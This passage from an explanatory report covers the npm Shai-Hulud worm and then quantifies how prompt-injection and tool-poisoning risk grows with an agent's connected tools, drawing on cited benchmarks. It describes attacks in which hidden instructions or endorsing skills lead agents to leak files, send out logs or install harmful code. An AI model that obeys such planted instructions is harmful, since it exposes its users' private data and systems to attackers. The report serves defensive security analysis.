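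Some much larger published counts are of GitHub repositories that the worm created to publish stolen data, not of infected projects. Unit 42 (2025), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted over 25,000 of these repositories, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) later collected more than 30,000. The worm often created several with nearly the same contents, because automated build systems ran the same installation repeatedly. The repositories belonged to a few hundred accounts, but even the number of accounts is not a count of victims, because the worm sometimes published one victim's data from another's account.

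Wiz estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the rest were on automated build and test systems, which install packages with nobody watching.

### What stopped the worm, and for how long

In September, GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), these steps and quick work by maintainers prevented what could have been "an endless stream of attacks". By 23 October GitHub considered the incident resolved, according to its statement in CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

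In November, much of the containment was done within hours. PostHog, an analytics company, had deleted its infected packages and cancelled the stolen tokens by 09:30 UTC on the 24th. Postman, which makes tools for software developers, had 17 infected packages. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that they were available for about six hours. npm's security team removed the infected packages of AsyncAPI, another affected project, at 11:46. The number of new repositories in Wiz's chart falls steeply over the same day.

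By Wiz's count, two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for over 60% of infections. This concentration helped defenders, because removing those two packages cut off most of the spread. It had also made the outbreak large, because both were among the three most widely used packages on the infected list.

But removing the infected packages did not recover the stolen credentials. Trigger.dev, a software company that had installed one of the packages, discovered the intrusion on 25 November, when someone using an engineer's account began overwriting code and closing proposed changes across its repositories. On 1 December, more than 200 new repositories of stolen data appeared in about twelve hours, and over 60% of the npm tokens Wiz found in the leaked data still worked. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that an attacker who held some tokens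 back could start a new campaign weeks or months later.

More campaigns did follow, though it is not clear that they relied on tokens from 2025. In August 2026 a worm based on Shai-Hulud, named ChainDrop, infected more than 430 packages with two billion installs a month between them, as Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported. It began with one maintainer's GitHub account. The infected versions carried valid proof of origin, because the attackers had sent them out through the project's normal release process. In September, researchers found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four more npm releases, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

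The worm kept returning partly because it relied on npm working as designed, running installation scripts and accepting valid tokens, rather than on a single fixable programming mistake. Preventing a repeat meant changing that design. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) lists several changes. Maintainers can now require a further approval before a release goes public, and version 12 of the npm program turns installation scripts off by default.

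The two episodes show a tradeoff in how quickly to accept new versions. Many npm developers let their tools install the newest compatible release of each dependency. This would have spread a Log4j fix through npm much faster than through Maven, but it also spreads malicious releases quickly. Pinning a dependency to one exact version protects against a malicious release but leaves old flaws in place, as happened in Java.

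GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits until an ordinary release is at least three days old before proposing it, but proposes security fixes at once. A three-day wait would have been longer than the six hours that Postman's infected packages were available.

### How far the comparison with prompt injection holds

Log4Shell and prompt injection both let attackers trigger actions by supplying text. Log4j didn't need to act on the text it recorded, so most users lost nothing by turning off the lookup feature. An agent does need to act on what it reads, because people use agents to read emails or web pages and decide what to do next. Developers can restrict which actions an agent can take after it reads something untrusted, but each restriction also blocks some useful actions.

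Hidden instructions are harder to find than the Log4j flaw. Anyone could check a program for that flaw by looking for log4j-core and its version number, and Google could do this for an entire registry within a week. A hidden instruction has no version number to check, and David C advises against relying on filters that block known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Tool poisoning is closer to the Log4j case than injection through emails or web pages, because a malicious skill or MCP server sits in a registry under a name that others can search for once somebody has identified it. That search can still miss copies, since developers who copy a skill's folder into their own repository may change its name and contents.

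Prompt injection is also less reliable than Log4Shell. The text that triggered Log4Shell worked on essentially any program with a vulnerable version and the right settings, while an injected instruction works only some of the time, which makes long cascades harder. If an attack needs three agents in a row to comply, and each does so one time in ten, it succeeds one time in a thousand, assuming the three chances are independent. An attacker can still send a thousand emails for almost no money and expect about one to succeed. Unreliability also makes defences harder to verify. An agent that refuses a hundred test injections may obey the next one, whereas a developer can confirm that a program no longer contains the faulty version of Log4j.

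Log4Shell and prompt injection differ most in how they can be repaired. Installing the right version of Log4j fixed Log4Shell in a given program, although the maintainers needed more than one attempt to produce that version and many users took years to install it. No update fixes prompt injection in the same way. Deleting a malicious web page removes only one instance, and retraining a model only lowers the success rate. David C points out that even SQL injection, which has a dependable fix, took a decade of breaches to become rare in websites.

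A Log4j fix had to pass through as many as nine levels of other people's packages, whereas a company that improves a model on its own servers can immediately deliver the improvement to everyone who uses the model through that company. The 308-day half-life is therefore a poor forecast for improvements to hosted models. It is more relevant to the code that skills and MCP servers depend on, because fixes to that code also have to pass through maintainers.

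The npm worm is closer to what an injected agent might do with its access. An agent often holds credentials for mail, code and cloud services, and an attacker who succeeds in injecting it could use them to plant instructions where other agents will read them. But every infected npm version had to pass through one registry, whose staff could delete it and block further uploads. Nobody has that control over all the emails, web pages and shared documents that agents read.

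## How risk changes with the number of connected tools

Every source an agent reads gives an attacker another chance to inject instructions. A short formula gives a first estimate of the combined risk, but its assumptions often don't hold for real agents.

### The chance of at least one successful injection

Suppose an agent reads from n sources in a month, and each has the same probability p of delivering an injection that the agent carries out. Suppose also that the outcome for one source has no bearing on the others. A single source does no harm with probability 1 − p, and all n sources do no harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one successful injection is whatever remains:

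1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Sources | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |

Up to about ten sources, the risk grows almost in proportion to their number. It passes 50% at 69 sources, then levels off as it approaches 100%. The average number of successful attacks keeps growing in proportion to the number of sources, which matters if each attack does separate harm.

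The probability p is the chance that a source contains a hostile instruction multiplied by the attack success rate, the chance that the agent obeys such an instruction. A p of 1% could mean that one source in a hundred is hostile and the agent always obeys, or that one in ten is hostile and the agent obeys a tenth of the time. Most published tests measure only the attack success rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

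Sources often share authors and software, so they can be compromised together. Suppose 100 servers come from ten developers with ten servers each. In a given month, each developer has a 1% chance of losing their account to an attacker, who then uses all ten servers to inject the agent successfully. Every server still has a p of 1%, but the chance of at least one success is 9.6%, down from 63.4% if the servers were compromised independently. The average number of successes is still one, because successes now come ten at a time.

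The number of installed tools can also be the wrong number to put in the formula. A tool's reply reaches the model only if the agent calls the tool. If an agent has 100 servers connected but calls only five, the risk from replies is 4.9% at a p of 1%. A single mail server can deliver thousands of messages from strangers, so for replies it makes more sense to count messages than servers. For tool poisoning, every connected server counts, because the model normally reads the tool descriptions from all of them.

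Sources also differ in p. An agent with 99 sources at p = 0.01% and one at p = 10% has a total risk of 10.9%. Disconnecting the 10% source lowers the risk to 1%, while disconnecting any one of the others makes almost no difference.

### What Pynt's 92% measures

Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security products, reported that risk rises from 9% with one MCP server to 92% with ten, and this figure has been widely repeated. If each server independently carried a 9% risk, the combined risk for ten would be 61%, so Pynt must have counted something other than independent 9% risks.

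*Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (Yosef) reports Pynt's assessment of whether each of 281 popular MCP setups could do something sensitive, such as running code or changing files, and whether it took in text from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages. Of these setups, 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% took in untrusted text, and 9% met both conditions, which Pynt rated as high risk. Servers used together also count as high risk if one takes in untrusted text and another has a sensitive capability.

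Yosef did not disclose the formula behind the figures for several servers, as DeepLearning.AI's article *MCP Poses Security Risks* points out. But a simple calculation reproduces all of them. Treat the three percentages as separate groups, so that 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% only take in untrusted text, 9% do both and the remaining 6% do neither. Then 78% of servers take in no untrusted text, and 19% have no sensitive capability. If someone picks n servers at random, the chance that the set has both traits is

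1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n

The last term corrects for sets with neither trait, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice. The results match Pynt's figures for one, two, three, five and ten servers. So Pynt almost certainly calculated the 92% for random combinations of servers, rather than counting successful attacks or ten-server systems it had examined.

The calculation may also contain a mistake. According to Pynt's announcement, 9% of servers "combined both above traits", which suggests that the 9% is included in both the 72% and the 13%. In that case, 87% of servers take in no untrusted text, 28% have no sensitive capability and 24% have neither trait. The same method gives 75% for ten servers.

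| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Pynt's figures | If the 9% is part of the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 92% | 75% |

Pynt called the result "exploitation risk" in its publicity, and VentureBeat went a little further with the headline *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*. Pynt demonstrated a few attacks on real setups, including one in which an email led an agent to run code. These demonstrations show that some high-risk combinations are exploitable, but not how many.

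Pynt's figures support the narrower conclusion that someone who connects ten popular servers will probably end up with an agent that reads strangers' text and can also do something sensitive with it. They don't show how often such an agent will be attacked or how often the attacks will succeed. People also don't choose tools at random. Someone who wants an assistant to handle their email will connect both a mailbox and tools to act on its contents, so many real agents may have both traits with only two or three servers.

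### One hostile server among several

Unlike Pynt, *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured attacks, running 847 scenarios. Maloyan and Namiot adapted 710 of these from two existing collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137. The agents used five MCP servers, which handled files, code repositories, a database, Slack messages and deliberately hostile test cases. The models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

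In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of connected servers while an attacker controlled exactly one of them.

| Connected servers | Hostile servers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 78.3% |

The at-least-one formula cannot explain this rise, because the number of hostile sources stays the same while the number of other servers the attacker can try to misuse through the agent grows. Each added server cut the attacker's failure rate by about a fifth, as if it gave the attacker one more try with a 20% chance of success.

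In practice, both effects would operate together. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of being hostile. With one server, the risk is 1% × 47.8%, or about 0.5%. With five, the chance that at least one is hostile is 4.9%, so the risk is 4.9% × 78.3%, or about 3.8%, which is eight times as high.

Maloyan and Namiot also compared MCP with direct integrations, in which the host runs the same tools through ordinary function calls. They kept the hostile text, prompts and delays the same in both setups.

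| Attack | Direct integration | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instructions in a tool's reply | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

MCP's overall rate may also include attacks through sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request that the host run the model on text the server supplies. These attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time and have no equivalent in the direct integrations, so including them would make the comparison less fair.

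These results need confirmation before anyone relies on the exact numbers. The paper gives no error ranges or case counts for the rows in its table. According to the abstract, MCP raises success rates by 23–41%, but the differences in the table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, and the overall rate doubles. The rate for one server, 47.8%, is identical to the rate for instructions in retrieved resources, so the one-server test may have used a different mix of attacks from the others, which would explain some of the rise.

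It is also unclear why MCP would make the same hostile text so much more effective. Maloyan and Namiot blame the protocol for mixing text from all servers in the model's context without tracking its source. But a host that calls tools directly usually mixes their replies the same way. The rise with the number of servers is easier to explain, since an agent with more tools can do more for an attacker.

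Some attacks need only two connected servers. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested tool poisoning that made an agent send a record of its work to the attacker after finishing the user's task. The attack requires that the user has enabled the hostile server alongside a legitimate one, and that the host shows the model the hostile description and allows the extra call. Across 18 pairings of a model with a legitimate server, the attack succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs. In 16 of the pairings, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would probably not notice the attack.

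That test used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. With success rates this high, adding more servers can hardly make a hostile server more effective, so the risk depends mainly on whether the user ever connects a hostile server.

### The same attacks in seven applications

The attack success rate depends on the host as well as the model. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested four tool-poisoning attacks in November 2025 on seven hosts used mainly by programmers. The attacks aimed to read private files, record the user's activity, produce misleading links and run a script from the internet. The paper rated each result safe, partial (the attack ran with warnings or limits) or unsafe.

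| Host | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each had its partial result on a different attack. Some safe results did not depend on detecting an attack. For example, Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which the researchers treated as unable to produce such links.

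Much of the protection came from the model refusing to comply. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partly. A host that relies on the model's refusals may become less safe when a user switches to a weaker model.

The comparison is too small to rank the products reliably. Cursor used several models under its default settings, so its poor results may be partly due to the models. Cline's one failure and one of Cursor's four involved running a script after an explicit instruction to do so, which is a weaker test of hidden instructions. All seven products may have changed considerably since the comparison.

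### How well newer models resist

Several 2026 models are much harder to attack with prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that worked on many models. The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

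| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic decided which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had often tailored their attacks to those models. The reported models therefore faced attacks written mainly for other models.

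Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. In 23% of the runs, safety filters passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they would in ordinary use, but this made almost no difference to the success rate.

Repeated attempts also directly test the at-least-one formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against this older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attackers succeed in the easy ones within a few attempts but may still fail in the rest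 after a hundred. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger from repeated attacks of the same kind.

The results also depend on the agent's task. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. But when it operated a screen without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

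Attackers who adapt to a model succeed more often than those who use a fixed list of attacks. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 during coding tasks in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a browser, the rate without safeguards was about 31%. These tests are harsher than most real attacks because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times without anyone intervening.

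Published rates can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later September results gave 4.8%, most likely because they covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that met 30 such situations would have about an even chance of failing at least once.

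### Whether more sources can cancel the gain

When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on n times p, so if p falls to a tenth, an agent can take in ten times as many sources at about the same risk. The table's diagonals show this.

| Sources | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
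| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63.2% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attack success rate fell about sixfold for a single attempt and sevenfold for ten attempts. An agent would have to encounter six or seven times as many hostile messages to cancel out that improvement. Adding a few more servers would not normally increase exposure that much, but giving the agent a different kind of work might. For example, an agent once used to answer occasional questions might now read every incoming email and search hundreds of web pages a day.

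Suppose an office agent reads 1,000 outside texts a day, and one in 10,000 is hostile. It reads about 36 hostile texts in a year. If it obeys 0.6% of them, the chance of at least one successful injection that year is about 20%. A better model that obeys 0.1% lowers this to 3.6%. If the company then gives the agent six times as much to read, the risk returns to about 20%.

The figure of one hostile text in 10,000 is invented, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate. The tests in the system card and elsewhere start with an attack already in front of the model, so they don't measure how often agents encounter one. With the better model, the office agent's yearly risk would be about 0.04% if the true figure were one in a million and about 97% if it were one in a hundred.

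The share of hostile texts is also unlikely to stay constant. As more people give agents access to their email and money, planting malicious instructions becomes more profitable, and attackers can make up for a lower success rate by planting more of them. Better models have clearly reduced the chance that a given attack works, but without data on how often agents encounter attacks, nobody can tell whether the number of successful injections is rising or falling.

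## How harmless tools combine into harmful chains

An agent that can only fetch web pages cannot leak its user's files, because it cannot open them. If the user adds a file reader and an email tool, a hidden instruction on a web page can make the agent open a file and send the contents to a stranger. All three tools work as their developers intended, and reviewing each one separately would reveal nothing wrong.

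*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the three abilities required for such a leak: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating with the outside world. The third is easy to overlook because a tool can send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Willison lists leaks of this kind in more than a dozen commercial products. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor controls the whole combination when people combine tools from different developers, as MCP encourages.

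### Counting the possible chains

Suppose an agent has *a* tools that read outside content, *b* tools that reach private data and *c* tools that send something out. A leak needs one of each, so the number of possible chains is *a* × *b* × *c*.

| Reading tools | Private-data tools | Sending tools | Total tools | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
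| 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 1,728 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Doubling the number of tools of all three kinds multiplies the number of possible chains by eight, while doubling only one kind doubles it. The number of chains therefore depends on the mix of tools as well as the total. Eighteen tools can form 216 chains if there are six of each kind, but only 16 if there are sixteen of one kind and one of each of the others. An agent with no way to send anything out has no chains, however many other tools it has.

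The product is only an upper bound on the number of routes an attacker could use, because one tool's output may be useless to the next, the user's work may never call for the tool that reads the hostile text, or the model may refuse the instruction. The chains also aren't separate chances for the attacker, since all 216 depend on the same 18 tools and the same model. A model that ignores a hidden instruction blocks every chain at once.

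### How many possible chains work

Most chains that look possible in theory fail in practice. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,598 skills that had passed the ClawHub registry's security review. When the researchers picked chains only by matching the skills' labels, 16.5% worked in tests with the model GLM-5.1. When they kept only chains in which data could pass from each skill to the next and an ordinary task might plausibly use the skills together, 85.6% worked.

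This process left 612 chains. The 13,598 skills can form about 185 million ordered pairs, so harmful combinations appear to be rare. However, the search may have missed some because it capped the number of links it considered for each skill. In one chain, the first skill reads project pages on a code-hosting site and the second installs and runs projects, so text that a stranger posts on a public page can lead the agent to run the stranger's code.

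"Clean" here means that ClawHub's review found no problem. A separate scanner rated every skill safe in only 13.7% of the 612 chains. Reviewing skills one at a time may therefore catch more of these combinations than the paper's title suggests, though it would also reject many useful skills.

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They found 2,388 candidate tool chains and confirmed 365 flaws. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, or about one for every eight candidate chains. But only 140 of the flaws depended on content from outside, which is how indirect prompt injection arrives. The other 225 depended on hostile input from the agent's own user.

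Their tests also show that getting an agent to follow a particular chain can be hard. In a sample of 200 chains, requests written for that purpose worked 27% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the researchers repeatedly revised the requests based on what the agent did. An attacker who hides text on a web page usually can't watch the agent and revise the text accordingly.

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which traced data through the code of MCP servers, found a smaller gap between suspected and confirmed cases. Reviewers confirmed 424 of the 859 suspected cases, rejected 133 and could not decide on the other 302.

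### How common the three abilities are

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, classified 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model labelled each tool from its description and three reviewers checked the labels, which left 5,666 tools with a possible role in a leak. The researchers then ran those tools in a real host and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the three abilities.

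| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 (4.0%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Reaches private data | 406 (3.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
| Sends something out | 190 (1.6%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

Nearly all of the 1,062 tools had just one ability. Only two tools had all three, and only two servers could each supply a complete chain alone. Social media servers were the most likely to read outside content, development and testing servers to reach private data, and email and messaging servers to send something out.

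Multiplying the three tool counts gives about 37.6 million possible chains. No agent connects to the whole catalogue, so a more useful measure is how often a small set of servers contains all three abilities. If someone picked servers at random from this sample, the chance would be about 4% with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. In this range, the chance of having a complete chain grows considerably faster than the number of servers, rising about fivefold from five to ten servers and about threefold from ten to twenty.

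These percentages are well below Pynt's 92% for ten servers, which required only two traits and used much broader criteria. They are probably too low for real agents, because people choose tools that work together and many hosts can already read files or run commands without any added server. The confirmed counts are also incomplete, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain and others did not run reliably.

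### Ten chains in practice

Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine by pairing tools at random across servers and one from a single server. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using its default model. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once.

That result sounds more alarming than the success rate for individual runs, which was 36 out of 100. The ten chains succeeded in 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 of their ten runs. A chain that worked only one time in five would still have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, so nine out of ten chains can succeed at least once even when the attacks are fairly unreliable.

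The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a catalogue of music collections. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to link tools with unrelated purposes, which is plausible, but the evidence is mainly this one chain.

The tests also made the attack easier in two ways. The user's request told the agent to open the attacker's page, and the host ran every tool call without asking for approval. Running agents without approval is fairly common in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones let their agents run without approving each step.

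In a further test, the researchers kept one chain fixed and varied the model, the host and the wording of the hidden instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. The risk from the same three tools thus ranged from near zero to about 75%, depending on the model.

### Skills that pass review alone and fail together

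A chain's risk depends both on how often the agent follows it and on what happens when it does. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, express this as

r = a × q

where *a* is the probability that the agent activates a path, meaning that it uses the skills in that order and carries the results forward, and *q* is the probability that an activated path then does harm. (This *a* is unrelated to the tool count above.) If an agent activates a path in 40% of tasks and a quarter of those end in harm, the risk is 10%.

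Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests three ways in which skills that seem safe alone can fail together:

- **Capability flow:** one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, a skill that lists sensitive files supplies the names to a skill that changes access permissions.
- **Trust transfer:** a skill that reviews security gives a favourable verdict, and the agent then installs something harmful because it seems to have been approved.
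- **Authorisation confusion:** a skill offers advice or findings, such as a note that a request appears to be documented, and the agent treats the note as permission.

Trust transfer and authorisation confusion can happen without a hidden command, because the agent can go wrong by giving too much weight to an opinion. A filter that looks for instructions in data could therefore miss both.

Xie and colleagues ran 150 capability-flow cases on nine models. No attacks succeeded when only the first skill was available, and 1.4% succeeded when only the second was. With both available, the average attack success rate was 33.6%. Explicitly telling the agent to use both skills raised the rate only to 35.9%, so the agents mostly combined the skills on their own.

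The baseline is near zero partly because a run was scored as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target that the first had found, which an agent with one skill can hardly do. The comparison establishes that this kind of harm needs both skills, but not that either skill was harmless in other respects.

The average also hides large differences between models. The attack success rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 48.1% for GPT-5.5 but 4.4% for the older GPT-5.4, so a newer model isn't always less vulnerable to these attacks.

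Trust transfer had a larger effect. Across five models with 401 trials each, the average rate of harmful installations rose from 1.10% without an endorsement to 83.89% with one.

| Model | Without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.49% | 97.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |

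Resistance to one kind of failure seems to be a poor predictor of resistance to another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain under neutral wording, but it installed the harmful skill every time after an endorsement.

The evidence on authorisation confusion is weaker. Across ten models, agents approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% when another skill gave strong advice. The seven-point difference between the last two rates is a better estimate of what the advice added. The increase from 15.7% to 27.0% isn't evidence that skills fail in combination, because neither condition included advice from another skill.

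Milder advice had no such effect. In 52 cases that also tested plain findings, agents approved 18.4% of risky requests after reading the findings and 35.1% after reading the ordinary task description. The findings may have made reasons to refuse more prominent.

### Why many chains stop early

Agents often finish a task before they reach the hostile text, which a count of possible chains ignores because it treats every tool as equally likely to be used. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured this in agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. The study gave GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, and placed a hidden instruction in the reply to one of the first five tool calls.

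| Position of the hidden text | Trials | Agent met the text | Agent obeyed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st call | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2nd call | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3rd call | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4th call | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th call | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline comes from agents that never read the injected text. In one task, the agent was supposed to look up a week's meetings and then the contacts involved. It answered after reading only the calendar, so an instruction hidden in the contact list had no effect.

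Rashidi also suggests that agents become harder to divert after reading several harmless replies. Among agents that encountered the injected text, the share that obeyed it fell from 67% at the first position to 57% and then 29%, but the last two figures are based on seven encounters each. The overall rates are also imprecise because each position had only 20 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% rate is 39% to 78%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

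The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence about long tasks, because every task in the study needed only three tools. An agent that makes 30 calls will usually get past the fifth position. Raising the agents' turn limit from five to seven made no difference because they had already finished their work.

The attack had a 0% success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 at every position. When the hidden text was in the first reply, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 trials, so it could not have seen the text. It used tools in the other 11 and never obeyed. Rashidi predicts that the attack's success rate would approach that for GPT-4o-mini if Haiku had to use tools every time, but those 11 trials suggest otherwise. Still, as the prediction implies, an agent that avoids its tools is safer partly because it does less work.

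Rashidi measured how many steps come before the hostile text, but a leak also needs steps after it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied those later steps in *CompoSkill*, using 380 professional tasks and popular ClawHub skills that had passed review. They found that adding an intermediate skill, such as one that formats data for sending, could raise the attack success rate, but that the rate fell once a chain had more than three skills. A short chain may need the extra skill to pass data from one skill to the next, but each further step gives the agent another chance to stop, choose a different tool or lose the data.

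The last step can also be hard for attackers, at least against the more resistant models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested attackers who could revise their text up to 64 times. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 40.57% of tasks when they only had to alter the agent's answer, but in 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 81.43% and 28.52%. For DeepSeek V3.1, both were at least 90%, so a weaker model may offer little resistance at any step.

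### More routes, but fewer completions on each

As a chain of tool calls gets longer, the number of possible routes grows, but the agent becomes less likely to complete any one of them. For example, if an agent has six suitable tools for every step and completes each step half the time, each added step multiplies the number of routes by six and halves the chance of completing a given route.

| Steps | Possible routes | Chance of completing a given route |
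|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 25% |
| 3 | 216 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 3.1% |

Which effect matters more depends on whether each route gives the attacker a separate chance. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues calculate the risk that at least one of many paths fails, using the same formula that applies to independent sources. If each path has a risk of 0.1%, the total risk is 19% for 216 paths and 82% for 1,728. They describe this as an approximation for accounting purposes and don't claim that real failures are independent.

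The approximation also assumes that each path stays just as risky when others are added. That is unlikely for a single hostile message, because an agent that obeys it will normally follow only one path. If so, the activation probabilities of all the paths can't add up to more than 100%. Their average is then at most 0.46% with 216 paths and 0.06% with 1,728, so the total risk could stay the same even with eight times as many paths.

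More paths still help an attacker who can choose among them. The ten chains that Zhao and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how much. If an agent had one of these chains, picked at random, the attack would succeed 36% of the time on average. If it had two and the attacker used the better one, the average would be 52%. With five it would be 71%, and with all ten it would be 80%, the rate of the best chain. Attack success rose in a similar way when Maloyan and Namiot connected more servers, with each addition contributing less than the one before. The numbers are uncertain, since a chain that worked eight times out of ten may have done so by luck.

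Risk therefore grows fastest as an agent acquires its first complete chain of tools. Tools added after that mostly give the attacker better options. However many chains are available, attacks can't succeed more often than the model follows injected instructions.

To choose the best chain, an attacker needs some idea of which tools the agent has, but may be able to guess. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker who knew exactly which skills were installed with one who knew only the user's profession and looked up popular skills for it. At best, the first attacker got agents to carry data through a complete chain in 83.3% of tasks, and the second in 80.6%.

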